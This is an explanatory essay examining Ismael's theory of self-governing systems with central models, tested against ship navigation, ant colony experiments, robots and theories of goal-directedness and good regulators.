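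Ismael's 2014 chapter adds unity over time, which depends on memory to arrange separate experiences into one history. A ship needs relatively little of this unity. In clear weather its crew can steer by its current position alone, but the crew in the fog also needed a record of their last known position and of what they had done since.

### Three definitions compared

Ismael characterised self-governance in terms of a self-representational loop in 2010 and all-things-considered judgment in 2014. Her 2016 book also describes self-governing systems as "complex systems whose global behaviour is guided by a subsystem", a phrase Deng and Landsman quote in *Does physics make us free?*, their review of the book. The subsystem might be a company's chief executive, for example.

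| System | Self-representational loop (2010) | Judgment about the good of the whole (2014) | Guidance by a subsystem (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship that steers by a chart | Yes | Only if somebody weighs competing needs | Yes |
| Missile guided by onboard GPS | Yes, if it need not choose its own target | No | Yes |
| Timer that switches street lamps | No | No | Yes, taken literally |
| Village where everyone votes on everything | Only if the village keeps track of its situation and of the results | Yes, if the vote aims at the common good | Unclear |

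Even in the 2010 paper, the missile is a doubtful example of a self-governing system. Ismael says that such systems "form goals", but somebody else chooses a missile's target. One way to keep it on her list is to count intermediate goals, such as the next point where it should turn. The 2014 definition excludes it more clearly. The missile has no competing claims to weigh, and because it destroys itself when it succeeds, it is hard to see how success could be good for it.

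The 2016 phrase is too broad to use as a test by itself. A timer is part of a street-lighting system and guides the rest of it, but collects no information about the lamps. Ismael presumably means something narrower, since Deng and Landsman report that the book also discusses how a self comes to separate information about objects from information about its spatial relation to them. Deng and Landsman complain that she assumes the comparison between people and corporations instead of arguing for it.

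The village raises a different problem because the same people make the decision and carry it out, so no smaller group guides the others. Ismael could reply that the voting procedure is the subsystem, since she says in 2014 that a government is machinery for expressing the people's will, not a separate thing that imposes its own. But then it is unclear what "self" refers to in "self-governing". She says it can mean either the whole organised system or the point of view from which the system deliberates, and that ordinary usage supports both. "We, the jury" usually means all the jurors, but when an oil company acts, what acts seems more like the corporate standpoint than the company's employees.

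The 2010 definition is the most useful for finding out whether something steers itself, because it specifies a mechanism to look for. The 2014 definition is better for asking whether a system acts on its own behalf.

### The same ship as distributed cognition

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who worked in a US Navy research laboratory, used ship navigation to show that thinking can be spread across a group and its tools. In Keller and Bazerman, Bazerman calls Hutchins's case a paradigm of distributed cognition, which sounds like the opposite of Ismael's lesson.

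Near land, the team Hutchins observed had up to ten members and usually fixed the ship's position every three minutes. Two people, one on each side of the ship, sighted three landmarks and reported the bearings to a recorder, who wrote them down and read them aloud. The plotter drew them on the chart, while others checked the depth and the radar. The navigator and an assistant supervised the work and provided orders for the helmsman. According to Bazerman, nobody was aware of everything going on at any one moment.

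Hutchins treats this team as a cognitive system. He understands computation as moving representations from one medium to another, here from a telescopic sight to a telephone circuit, a written log and finally the chart. In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Blomberg distinguishes that claim from a bolder one he also finds in Hutchins, that the team itself has a form of agency and literally perceives, remembers and reasons. One could accept that the team computes the ship's position and still reject the bolder claim, which Blomberg calls contentious.

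Hutchins's and Ismael's accounts of the ship are largely compatible. Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, says that distributed cognition is a way of looking at all cognition, not a special kind of cognition. Some systems have one centre, some have several and others have none, so each system has to be investigated. The work of navigation can therefore be distributed among many people while the chart is its centre. Ismael can accept Blomberg's claim that such systems often have no clear locus of control in any one organism, because a chart isn't an organism.

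Hutchins and Ismael disagree about how to recognise a centre. Hutchins looks for places where information flows most densely, while Ismael looks for a hub where the system combines information and turns it into commands. These can be different places, since a telephone circuit may carry every bearing on the ship without combining any of them. They also disagree about systems with no centre. Hutchins includes insect societies and markets among the places to study cognition on a large scale, whereas Ismael holds that a system without a hub has no goals of its own.

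The studies of real crews also complicate Ismael's example. Her sailors know only their own jobs, but Seifert and Hutchins found that navigators started with the simplest tasks, such as taking bearings, and moved on to those that used the results. A plotter had therefore usually done the jobs in which earlier mistakes arose. Some ships also had an evaluator, who only checked the others' work. Ismael may still be right that a map could guide a ship whose crew lacked such understanding, but that crew would probably miss more errors.

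Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a large ship that lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering a harbour. After chaotic attempts, the team settled on a new way of dividing the calculations. Conscious reflection played some part, but the new division of labour arose mainly as individuals adapted to what their own tasks seemed to require. Hutchins argues that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did. This counts against Ismael's suggestion that the map would need to represent the crew's work if that work broke down, because here it did break down, and the crew reorganised much of it before anyone had represented the new arrangement.

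## What does a central model let a system do that a leaderless one cannot?

A central model lets a system change its responses as soon as its situation or goal changes, without having to relearn them first. Ismael calls this flexibility, and thinks it explains why central models exist despite the resources they require.

### Fixed, adaptive and flexible systems

Ismael describes each system by its response function, the mapping from the stimuli it receives to what it does. In the simplest case, the mapping never changes. If s is the stimulus and a is the action, then:

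a = f(s)

A smoke alarm works this way. In what Ismael calls an adaptive system, experience gradually alters the mapping. If w stands for whatever experience adjusts, such as the strength of a habit, then:

a = f(s, w), where w changes slowly

A pigeon that gets grain for pecking at a green light will keep pecking there for a while after the grain moves to a red light, because it takes repeated failures to change the habit. In a self-governing system, the action depends on the stimulus, a stored model m, the system's position x in that model, and a goal g:

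a = F(s, m, x, g)

If m, x and g stay the same, this is an ordinary response function. When the position or the goal changes, the whole function changes immediately. The ship in the fog, for example, needed four different orders for the same depth reading.

Response functions can change for other reasons too. Parts wear out, some systems behave partly by chance, and a frog embryo's responses become more complex according to an innate programme. Ismael doesn't count these changes as flexibility because they don't track changes in circumstances.

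Because F never has to change, we can also describe the ship as a fixed system with many inputs if we count the chart, the position and the goal as extra stimuli. The classification therefore depends on where we draw the line between what a system senses and what it stores, and an ant colony's scent trails could fall on either side.

A system can also switch responses quickly without a model. A single internal variable, such as hunger, is enough to change how an animal reacts to the smell of food. The special advantage of a model is that it gives correct responses to combinations the system has never met. Suppose a ship could be at any of 100 positions and bound for any of 20 ports. A crew that learned a separate order for every combination would need 2,000 orders, and 100 more for each new port. A crew with a chart can mark a new port once and work out a course to it from anywhere.

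### When a model is worth its cost

Ismael says a response function is attuned to a circumstance if it varies when the circumstance varies. It stays attuned only if the structure that regulates it can change as quickly as the circumstance does. Conditioning is enough when circumstances change slowly compared with the time it takes to learn.

She gives no formula, but a simple one captures the trade-off. Suppose relearning takes a time L and the circumstance changes once every T. As long as T is longer than L, an adaptive system responds wrongly for a fraction L/T of the time. If relearning takes two days and the circumstance changes every hundred days, the system is wrong 2% of the time. If the change comes every four days, it is wrong half the time, and if it comes every day, the system never catches up. Now suppose that wrong responses cost e per day, that running a model costs c per day,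 and that the model corrects the response without delay. The model is worth having when:

eL/T > c

Ismael's main example of a circumstance that changes too quickly for conditioning is the location of an animal that moves freely. A barnacle, which stays where it settles, has much less need to track its location.

A model helps when the right action depends on something the present stimulus doesn't reveal, such as a harbour beyond the horizon. Rapid change alone isn't enough to justify one. As Ismael notes, behaviour can match location without a model if each place supplies its own stimulus. Woodlice, for example, move about more in dry air than in damp air, so they tend to collect in damp places without storing information about where those places are.

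### Long plans and a single point of influence

Ismael also says that a self-representational loop lets a system carry out complex plans over a long time, with each step depending on how far the plan has got and on a target the system can't yet sense. In her 2006 paper, she uses this point to explain why people remember their pasts instead of discarding each experience once it has told them where they are. Someone who keeps an explicit record of the past can make promises, take on commitments and carry out a long project in stages.

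The other benefit is that outsiders can influence the system through a single place. If you want someone to pack a suitcase, you only have to ask, and they will coordinate their own arms and legs. A legislature that wants Walmart to stop selling bullets can order the head office to stop instead of visiting every shop. Ant colonies and free markets have no such centre, so anyone who wants to redirect them has to alter many scattered variables that are hard to identify. Ismael adds that guerrilla armies are hard to defeat for the same reason, so a single point of influence can also be a weakness.

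Her contrast needs a qualification, because some self-organising systems do have a single control. Turning up the pump of a laser, for example, changes the whole beam. But the pump can only be turned up or down, so nobody can use it to give the laser an instruction like "pack for a week in Norway" and leave it to work out the details.

### Brooks's robots

However, each pass through the loop takes time and computation. Ismael accepts that reflexes are often much better at guiding rapid movement, and that even a self-governing system should send only a small fraction of its behaviour through the loop.

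She illustrates the alternative with robots from Rodney Brooks's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many earlier mobile robots built a model of their surroundings, planned a path and only then moved, which made them slow. In the 1980s Brooks built robots from many simple units, each of which connected sensors to motors fairly directly. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting soda cans. After Herbert drove up to a can, the arm started reaching when its own controller detected that the wheels had stopped, without any message from the unit that did the driving. The hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers.

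Ismael grants that such robots are extremely fast in a wide range of environments, but she says their response functions are inflexible and that nobody can program them to carry out complex long-term plans without adding a self-representational loop.

Another robot from the same laboratory supports Ismael's view, though it also shows how little central machinery the loop may need. Around 1990, Maja Matarić built Toto, which followed walls and stored each landmark it recognised as a small separate process linked to its neighbours. When somebody chose a landmark as the goal, its process sent a signal through the network, and Toto used the signals reaching its current landmark to decide which way to go. Matarić had to add a map to let Toto head for different goals from different places, as Ismael would expect, but the map was spread across the network and no separate planner read it.

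### A shortcut that opens late

If Ismael is right, an ant colony should be poor at adapting its behaviour to new circumstances. Experiments with Argentine ants, which mark their routes with scent, partly confirm this.

In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) connected a nest to food by a two-branched bridge, with one branch twice as long as the other. When both branches were open from the start, the ants usually came to favour the short one, although no ant needed to compare the two. Ants that happened to take the short branch got back sooner, so scent built up faster there and attracted more ants.

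In another version, only the long branch was open for the first half hour. After the researchers added the short branch, most of the ants in most trials stayed on the long one. A formula that Deneubourg and colleagues published in 1990 for Argentine ants' choices shows why. If A ants have already passed along one branch and B along the other, the chance that the next ant takes the first branch is approximately:

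(20 + A)² / [(20 + A)² + (20 + B)²]

When no ants have passed, the next ant has a 50% chance of taking the short branch. If 200 ants have used the long branch and none the short one, that chance is less than 1%. The scent evaporates, which this formula leaves out, but the ants on the long branch keep renewing it.

A ship's crew who learned of a shorter channel could use it on their next voyage. The colony could not make this kind of change, which supports Ismael's claim about inflexibility. But in the same experiment, colonies facing identical bridges behaved differently because one had used the long branch first and the other had not. This counts against another of her claims, that a self-governing system's behaviour depends on much more than the present stimulus, including what it has already done, and that "no such thing is possible for a self-organizing system". The past can evidently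 affect a self-organising system's response without making the response flexible.

### A maze that changes

In *Optimisation in a natural system*, Reid, Sumpter and Beekman (2011) gave Argentine ants a harder problem, a maze based on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs under set rules. Each junction represented an arrangement of three discs, and each passage represented a legal move. The ants only had to get from their nest to some sugar, but there were 32,768 possible routes without turning back. The two shortest ran along the outside edges.

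The researchers tested 60 colonies, half with 500 workers and half with 1,000. Half the colonies of each size had at least two hours to explore the maze before the researchers put sugar in it. An hour after adding the sugar, they blocked whichever of two connecting bridges the ants used more, and watched for another hour.

Argentine ants tend to follow edges, so they might have found the shortest routes without responding to length. Reid and colleagues therefore ran a modified test with 24 colonies of 1,000 workers each. After an hour, they closed both outer bridges and opened a new one in the middle. The table shows what share of the colonies with a clear trail used a shortest route.

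| Colonies | End of first hour | An hour after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 500 workers, no earlier exploration | 43% | 73–79% |
| 1,000 workers, no earlier exploration | 93% | 73–79% |
| Either size, earlier exploration | 93% | 90–93% |
| Modified maze, no earlier exploration | 83% | 86% |
| Modified maze, earlier exploration | 100% | 100% |

The last two results after the change are less reliable, because by then only seven colonies in each group still had a clear trail. Some colonies had eaten their fill and stopped foraging.

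Reid and colleagues conclude that these ants can forage effectively in a changing environment, contrary to earlier studies. But the two experiments posed different problems. Goss and colleagues left the old route open, so their ants could keep collecting food from it and renewing its scent, whereas in the maze the old route no longer worked. A colony may therefore be good at recovering from a failure but poor at exploiting an improvement.

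The colonies also took time to adjust. In the first ten minutes after the change to the modified maze, only a quarter of the colonies that had explored it earlier began using a shortest route, and only 8% of the others did. In the original maze, the ants first made a zigzag trail from the blockage to the other bridge, and this longer trail faded as more ants used the shorter one. In Ismael's terms, this is adaptation rather than flexibility. A crew with a chart of the original maze could have worked out the alternative route before setting off. The crew would have had less of an advantage in the modified maze, because their chart wouldn't have shown the new bridge and they would have had to explore too.

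Some of the adjustment may also have come from individual ants. Ants that reached the blockage searched nearby for a way around instead of simply following the strong scent back the way they had come. Reid and colleagues suggest that an internal compass gave them a sense of direction. *A mathematical model of foraging in a dynamic environment* (Ramsch, Reid and colleagues, 2012) later reproduced the results by combining one scent with directional information used by each ant. A colony's ability to adapt therefore doesn't always show what self-organisation can do with very simple parts.

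### Ants and people carrying the same load

A colony is difficult to compare with a deliberating person because they rarely face the same task. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people, alone and in groups, the same task of moving a load through a confined space.

Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* describes a puzzle in which longhorn crazy ants had to move a T-shaped load through two doorways. The load fit only after an indirect series of turns, and the obvious move, pushing the long end in first, didn't work. These ants are about 2.5 mm long and often carry large items together. The load smelled of food, and their nest lay beyond the second doorway. The researchers built the puzzle in different sizes with the same proportions, including one large enough for 26 people.

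Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Groups of about seven succeeded roughly half the time, and groups of about 80 always succeeded eventually. Dreyer and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation with simple rules. An ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving.

When a large group of ants carries a load, one newcomer can't easily change the load's direction. The load therefore tends to slide along a wall until it reaches an opening, whereas a small group wanders and gets stuck. Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence a form of short-term memory, held by the group rather than by any single ant. Czaczkes (2025), in *Memory encoded in the interactions of ants*, considers this the most exciting part of the study.

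People did better on average because they understood the puzzle well enough to ignore many hopeless moves. Giancotti reports that about 60% of people working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts. The researchers barred some groups from speaking or gesturing and made them wear masks and glasses, so they could communicate only by pulling. About 17% of these groups solved it in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with about 75% of the groups that could talk.

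The comparison between silent and talking groups is more informative about central models than the one between ants and people, because everyone in it had the same kind of brain. Each person in a silent group could think about the puzzle, but the group had no good way to combine their thoughts. In effect, the first few people to pull took a majority vote, and everyone else quickly went along with it. The groups that talked spent tens of seconds discussing what to do before they moved, which is the kind of delay Ismael describes.

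The result doesn't show what a shared model does by itself, because talking also lets people correct one another and choose a leader. According to the research team's own summary, the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, groups that talked performed about as well as their average member working alone and no better than their best one. A central process can therefore waste good information as well as combine it.

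Another experiment seems to show ants preparing for a later stage of a task, one of the abilities that Ismael associates with a self-representational loop. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* (2025) describes a corridor 3 cm long filled with 70 to 75 beads, most of which the ants had to remove before a large piece of food could pass. The group could clear a path before the food arrives without representing the journey if a local cue, such as a fresh scent mark, makes an ant remove nearby objects. To show that the ants were following a plan in Ismael's sense, an experimenter would need evidence that they cleared a different path as soon as the destination changed.

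### Simon's ant and the desert ant

Ismael supports her view of ants with an example from Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon describes an ant taking a winding path across a beach. He says the path's complexity comes largely from the beach, since the ant deals with obstacles only when it meets them.

Ismael argues that a self-governing system's behaviour can be more complex than what it senses, because its actions depend on internal variables as well as the present stimulus. If an ant's action depends only on the present stimulus, the same stimulus always produces the same action, so the ant's behaviour can't be more complex than what it senses. She calls people "wild cards" because so many internal variables affect how they react to a piece of news.

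Simon's example doesn't support such a sharp contrast. His ant has a general sense of where home is, so it does more than react to the sand in front of it. Simon suggested that human beings are fairly simple too, and that much of the complexity in their behaviour comes from their environment.

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* depend even more clearly on internal information. A forager may follow a long, winding path across almost featureless ground, but when it finds food it runs nearly straight back to the nest. It does this by path integration, continually updating an estimate of the nest's direction and distance, using the sky as a compass. If an experimenter moves an ant that is about to go home, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it to the nest from where it was picked up.

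In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested how these ants measure distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from their nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they glued pig-bristle stilts to some ants' legs and shortened the legs of others to stumps. They let the ants walk home in a separate channel. Ants with normal legs began searching for the nest after about 10.2 metres, those on stilts after about 15.3 metres, and those on stumps after about 5.8 metres.

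The altered ants took about as many steps home as they had on the way out, but their steps were now longer or shorter. When they later walked both ways on their altered legs, they judged the distance home about correctly. The ants' estimate of their own position controlled where they stopped, even when it was wrong.

A desert ant therefore has self-locating information and compares it with a goal, and circuits in a fly's brain similarly compare the fly's heading with a goal direction. It is less clear whether the ant has anything like the chart. A running estimate of the way home needn't include any other places, and researchers disagree about whether insects combine their memories of routes and landmarks into a map. But Ismael counts a GPS missile as self-governing, and by that modest standard a desert ant should probably count too.

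A forager's ability to run straight home after a winding journey doesn't make its colony self-governing, since no process combines the foragers' estimates into a position for the colony. It also doesn't show that Argentine ants navigate the same way. Reid and colleagues note that researchers had not yet shown this ability in any species that recruits large numbers of ants by scent.

Individual navigation can still help a group. Ofer Feinerman, one of Dreyer's co-authors, describes an example in *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. He says that ants carrying a load together would get stuck in dead ends if they relied only on their collective motion. Individual ants use their "navigational know-how" to free the group. Individual ants can therefore supply intelligence that the group lacks,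 which partly reverses the usual picture of a clever colony made of mindless ants.

Ismael admits that complex behaviour is not a positive test for self-governance. In a footnote, she says that comparing behaviour with the stimulus works only for deterministic systems. A robot that chose its turns by an internal random process would take a complicated path across an empty floor even without a model. She also sees no neutral way to measure how complex a stimulus is. Two patterns of activity in the eye's cone cells may differ physically without looking any different. She thinks nobody has explained, without assuming the answer, what makes a difference "available" to the system and therefore worth counting. An experiment like the one with stilts avoids this problem, because the experimenter changes the supposed internal variable and looks for the effect.

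### Is a scent trail a stored model?

A scent trail is a record of where ants have been, and what a colony does next depends on it. If s is the stimulus and p is the state of the trails, the colony's response is a = f(s, p), which looks like a simpler version of Ismael's formula for a self-governing system. She could reply that the trails are part of the environment and so belong with the stimulus. But a ship's chart is also outside the sailors who use it, and she includes it in the ship. It would be arbitrary to count the chart as internal and the trail as external just because of where they are.

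Her requirement of an objective format doesn't by itself exclude trails either, because a trail leads from nest to food wherever any particular ant is. But the colony has no process that combines this information with self-locating information or with the information in other trails. A crew with a chart of the nest and two food sites could work out a direct course between the sites. Two scent trails that meet at the nest contain some of the same information, but the ants have no procedure for deriving that course from them. Like a pillar in a termite nest, a trail affects only the insects that reach it.

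The maze experiment is the best reason to doubt this reply. Colonies that had explored the empty maze later solved it better, so they benefited from scent left before there was any food to find. This resembles making a map before choosing a destination. However, Reid and colleagues also found that single ants walked and turned faster on a maze with exploration scent, walking at 10.6 mm per second compared with 8.6 on a clean one. They think this explains at least part of the benefit. If so, the scent may have helped mainly by changing how the ants moved, not by giving them a layout they could use to plan a route.

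Ismael can't conclude that an ant colony has no hub just because ants follow simple rules, since her sailors do too. If ants' responses to one another's marks combined a record of places with the colony's current situation and a goal, the marks would work as a map. Toto's network of landmarks shows that simple parts can do this. One test for such a map would be to change a single fact or goal and see whether the colony immediately responds correctly in many situations, including new ones. In the bridge and maze experiments, the colonies found new routes only by sending ants along them.

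## Does pursuing a goal require a central hub?

On almost any account of goal pursuit, a system can pursue a goal without a hub. Ismael accepts this, and recommends self-organisation as the default explanation for apparently purposeful activity in nature. In her 2010 paper, she distinguishes acting in a way that brings about an end, as termites do when they build a mound, from representing an end and choosing how to reach it. She claims that a system needs a self-representational loop to form its own goals and reason about how to achieve them.

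This narrower claim is hard to test because "goals of its own" has two meanings. A goal can be a system's own because it comes from the system's needs instead of a designer's, or because the system represents the goal and would act differently if another goal replaced it. A bacterium swimming towards food seems to have its own goal in the first sense, but perhaps not in the second. A guided missile has its own goal only in the second sense, since it represents a target that serves none of its needs. Much of the disagreement between Ismael's account and its rivals comes from this ambiguity.

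### Persistence and plasticity

The least demanding accounts consider only how a system behaves. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, whose work helped to found cybernetics, explained purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system detects how far it is from a target state and acts to reduce the difference. The philosopher Ernest Nagel later required that a goal-directed system recover from disturbance and reach its goal from different starting points. Babcock and McShea call these abilities persistence and plasticity in *Agency as Internal Control*.

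A thermostat meets these conditions with one sensor and one switch, so if goal-directedness requires nothing more, it doesn't require a hub. But a marble in a bowl also meets them, since it rolls back to the bottom from wherever someone pushes it. Beni and Friston (2024) note in *Carving teleology at its joints* that on one reading of Nagel, every process that restores an equilibrium would count as goal-directed.

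We also can't tell from behaviour alone which goal a system has. DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency*, point out that animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, yet nobody thinks that death is their goal. Most living things also stay close to the ground, and it would be just as odd to call that a goal.

We can narrow the choice by asking what the system would have done in other circumstances. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, uses the example of a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if it had run straight on, so would the cheetah. An experimenter can test for this pattern by changing the circumstances while the goal stays the same, or the goal while the circumstances stay the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes to suit. Fulda thinks an amoeba hunting smaller single-celled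 organisms shows the same pattern, although it has no brain. The circumstances are easy to vary for either organism, but the goal is harder. A ship's crew can mark a new port on the chart, but it is hard to see how anyone would give an amoeba a new destination.

### The beetle and the sky

Babcock and McShea attribute persistence and plasticity to a system's surroundings. In their field theory, something pursues a goal when a larger structure, which they call a field, directs it from outside. Sunlight directs a turning sunflower, and chemical gradients that extend over many cells direct the cells of an embryo. They argue that the genes in a single cell couldn't direct the cell by themselves, because those genes contain no information about where it should go.

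Babcock and McShea's main example is a dung beetle, which gathers a ball of dung and moves it away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. It keeps to its course over stones and through grass, using the pattern of polarised light in the sky. They cite a 2013 study by Marie Dacke and colleagues in which beetles could no longer navigate away from the pile when head shields blocked their view overhead. Babcock and McShea conclude that the light guides the beetles, rather than an internal map.

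The experiment shows that a beetle needs to see the sky, but it doesn't rule out that the beetle also stores information. A crew steering by the stars would also get lost under cloud, however good their chart. Babcock and McShea themselves mention neurons in the beetle's brain whose activity corresponds to "celestial snapshots". The sky also looks much the same from either side of a dung pile, so a beetle can't use the light to locate the pile. It can use the light to walk in a straight line, which leads away from the pile if the beetle starts there.

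Babcock and McShea also argue that a map would be a fragile guide, because any mismatch between the map and the ground could send a beetle the wrong way. This is a good objection to an uncorrected map, but Ismael's loop continually corrects the map. The desert ants on stilts are harder for field theory to explain, because an internal estimate, not the sky, determined how far they walked.

#### Agency as internal control

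Babcock and McShea say that something is an agent to the extent that the fields guiding it are inside it, so having a goal is not enough. A swimmer caught in a rip current moves steadily away from the shore, but the current is in control. Another swimmer leaves the same shore to escape noisy children. The noise is also an outside influence, but the wish for quiet is a state of the swimmer's own brain, and it directs the smaller areas that control the muscles. For Babcock and McShea, agency increases with the number and depth of these nested structures.

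Babcock and McShea's account implies that a bacterium has more agency when there is no food gradient to follow, because nothing outside is directing it, even though it will eventually starve. They accept this, and say that organisms do best by giving up some of their agency to their surroundings. They also attribute a little agency to a hurricane, because its large rotating mass of air directs the smaller eye and eye wall inside it.

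They use "control" in the weak sense in which a laser's light controls its atoms, so internal control doesn't imply a hub. The brain state behind the swimmer's wish for quiet might be part of a hub, but a hurricane's rotation isn't, because it doesn't combine information about the storm with anything else.

### Goals that come from staying alive

Organisational accounts, which Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Xabier Barandiaran defend, among others, start with what an organism must do to keep existing. A cell's enzymes and membrane constrain the flow of matter and energy through it, and that flow lets the cell rebuild its enzymes and membrane. Moreno and Mossio call this mutual dependence closure of constraints. As Fulda explains their view, agency is such a system's capacity to deal with its surroundings in ways that maintain its organisation.

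López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) observe in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in stable ways, but that the standards for success have different origins. A thermostat set to 20 °C is working properly when the room is at 20 °C, because somebody wants that temperature. The cell's standard comes from its own need for food, without which it loses the organisation that lets it search. This difference is a reason to treat a bacterium differently from a thermostat.

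The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by alternating straight runs with random tumbles. Its runs are longer when the concentration of food is rising, so on average it moves towards the food. The cell detects the rise by comparing the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, which requires a brief chemical memory. But it doesn't need to represent where it is or where the food is.

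Outside a food gradient, the bacterium keeps running and tumbling with no overall direction. Babcock and McShea expect Moreno and Mossio to deny that this movement is agency, because it does nothing to maintain the cell. The two accounts therefore disagree about when the bacterium is most an agent, but neither requires a hub. Closure is a property of the whole network, and no part has to collect information from the others.

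Organisational accounts are the most serious challenge to Ismael's statement that self-organising systems have no goals of their own. If a goal is a system's own when the system's existence depends on it, a bacterium has a goal of its own and a GPS missile doesn't. Ismael could reply that a bacterium can't set a different goal or compare ways of reaching the one it has. That reply is consistent with the organisational account of need, so it would be clearer to say that self-organising systems don't represent goals of their own.

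Fulda sees a problem with the organisational account, because if closure of constraints fully explains what an organism does, it is unclear what talk of goals adds. The philosopher Denis Walsh's rival ecological account treats goals as basic to explaining why an organism responds as it does, but leaves out what in the organism's physical make-up makes those responses possible. Fulda suggests combining the two accounts by first identifying agents from their patterns of response and then looking for the organisation that produces those patterns. Since a cheetah and an amoeba can produce the same pattern by very different means, the first step can't reveal whether an agent has a central hub.

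### How far ahead a system looks

Beni and Friston grade goal-directedness by how far into the future a system's model extends. They use the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. It describes a system as keeping its observations unsurprising according to a generative model, which relates hidden causes to the observations they produce. An observation to which the model gives probability p has a surprisal of −ln p, which is about 0.7 for an even chance and 4.6 for a 1% chance. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, so lowering it also limits surprisal.

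Some systems lower only their present free energy. Others also lower their expected free energy, which depends on what would happen after each possible action, and this requires a model with temporal depth. Beni and Friston say that people can therefore have goals, meaning intended future states that may never come about, while the weather can't. They say that evolution can't have goals either, following the biologist Ernst Mayr, who said that a migrating bird acts purposefully but that historical processes do not.

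A thermostat has almost no temporal depth, whereas a crew planning a route around a reef has to consider where each turn would leave the ship. Planning of this kind is close to Ismael's idea of self-governance. To choose between possible actions, a system has to combine information about its present situation and the effects of each action with a preference among those effects, then use the result to direct what it does. The model that does this could be spread through the whole system, but Ismael allows a hub to be spread out too.

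However, describing a system with such a model doesn't show that it contains one. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) point out that an observer can interpret even simple feedback systems as making inferences from a model the observer supplied. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly note that pendulums, power grids and candles may all fit the kind of statistical description the free energy principle relies on. Applying Beni and Friston's scale therefore requires evidence that the system itself compares possible futures.

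### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a famous theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If this were true in a strong sense, anything that reliably kept itself or its surroundings in a target state would contain a model.

Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it made outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimised their entropy. They counted it as a model if it always gave the same response to the same state of the system. Suppose an automatic awning has to keep a café table dry. When it rains, the table stays dry only if the awning is open, and when the sun shines, it stays dry either way. An awning that is always open does the job perfectly. By Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the weather, although it responds to sun and rain in the same way.

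Suppose another awning opens whenever it rains, but on sunny days opens or stays closed at random. The table stays just as dry, but this awning has no fixed response to sunshine, so it isn't a model by the same definition. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the complaint about the first awning in general terms, saying the theorem really shows that certain agents have a deterministic policy, which could be the same action in every state.

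#### What a thermostat "believes"

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that applies to all good regulators, using a different idea of a model. They divide the world into an agent and an environment, each with its own possible states, and assume that both change deterministically in discrete steps. The agent may sense only part of the environment. An observer then specifies a good set, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success.

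Suppose a room should stay between 19 °C and 21 °C. It warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat's sensor reports only whether the room is at 19 or below, at 21 or above, or in between. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 and off at 21, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

| Temperature now | Heater now | Temperature next | Heater next |
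|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | On | 20 | On |
| 20 | On | 21 | Off |
| 21 | Off | 20 | Off |
| 20 | Off | 19 | On |

These four combinations form a closed cycle inside the good set, which makes the thermostat a good regulator in Virgo and colleagues' sense. In the cycle, the heater is on only when the room is at 19 or 20, and off only when the room is at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as a belief that it is at 20 or 21.

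These beliefs also change as a reasonable person's would. If the room is at 19 or 20 with the heater on, it must be at 20 or 21 one step later. When the sensor reports that the room has reached the upper limit, only 21 remains possible. The heater switches off, and 21 fits the belief that goes with "off". Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs according to which its goal is always satisfied.

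This result needs few assumptions because the model can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. Its "belief" about the door never changes, so there is little reason to take the interpretation seriously. A detective is at the other extreme and keeps revising the list of possible suspects as clues come in. The observer also chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and which cycle or other closed set of states to consider, so the model depends on the observer as well as the agent.

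The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an agent has a hub. The agent's state can be the position of a single switch or the combined state of a million termites. If a termite colony kept the humidity of its nest within some range, an observer could attribute beliefs about the humidity to the colony as a whole. But no part of the colony would have to read the colony's overall state or use it in a calculation.

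### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid trivial models by requiring an agent to be good at many goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the full state of the environment and has at least two possible actions. Somebody gives it a goal, which is either a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

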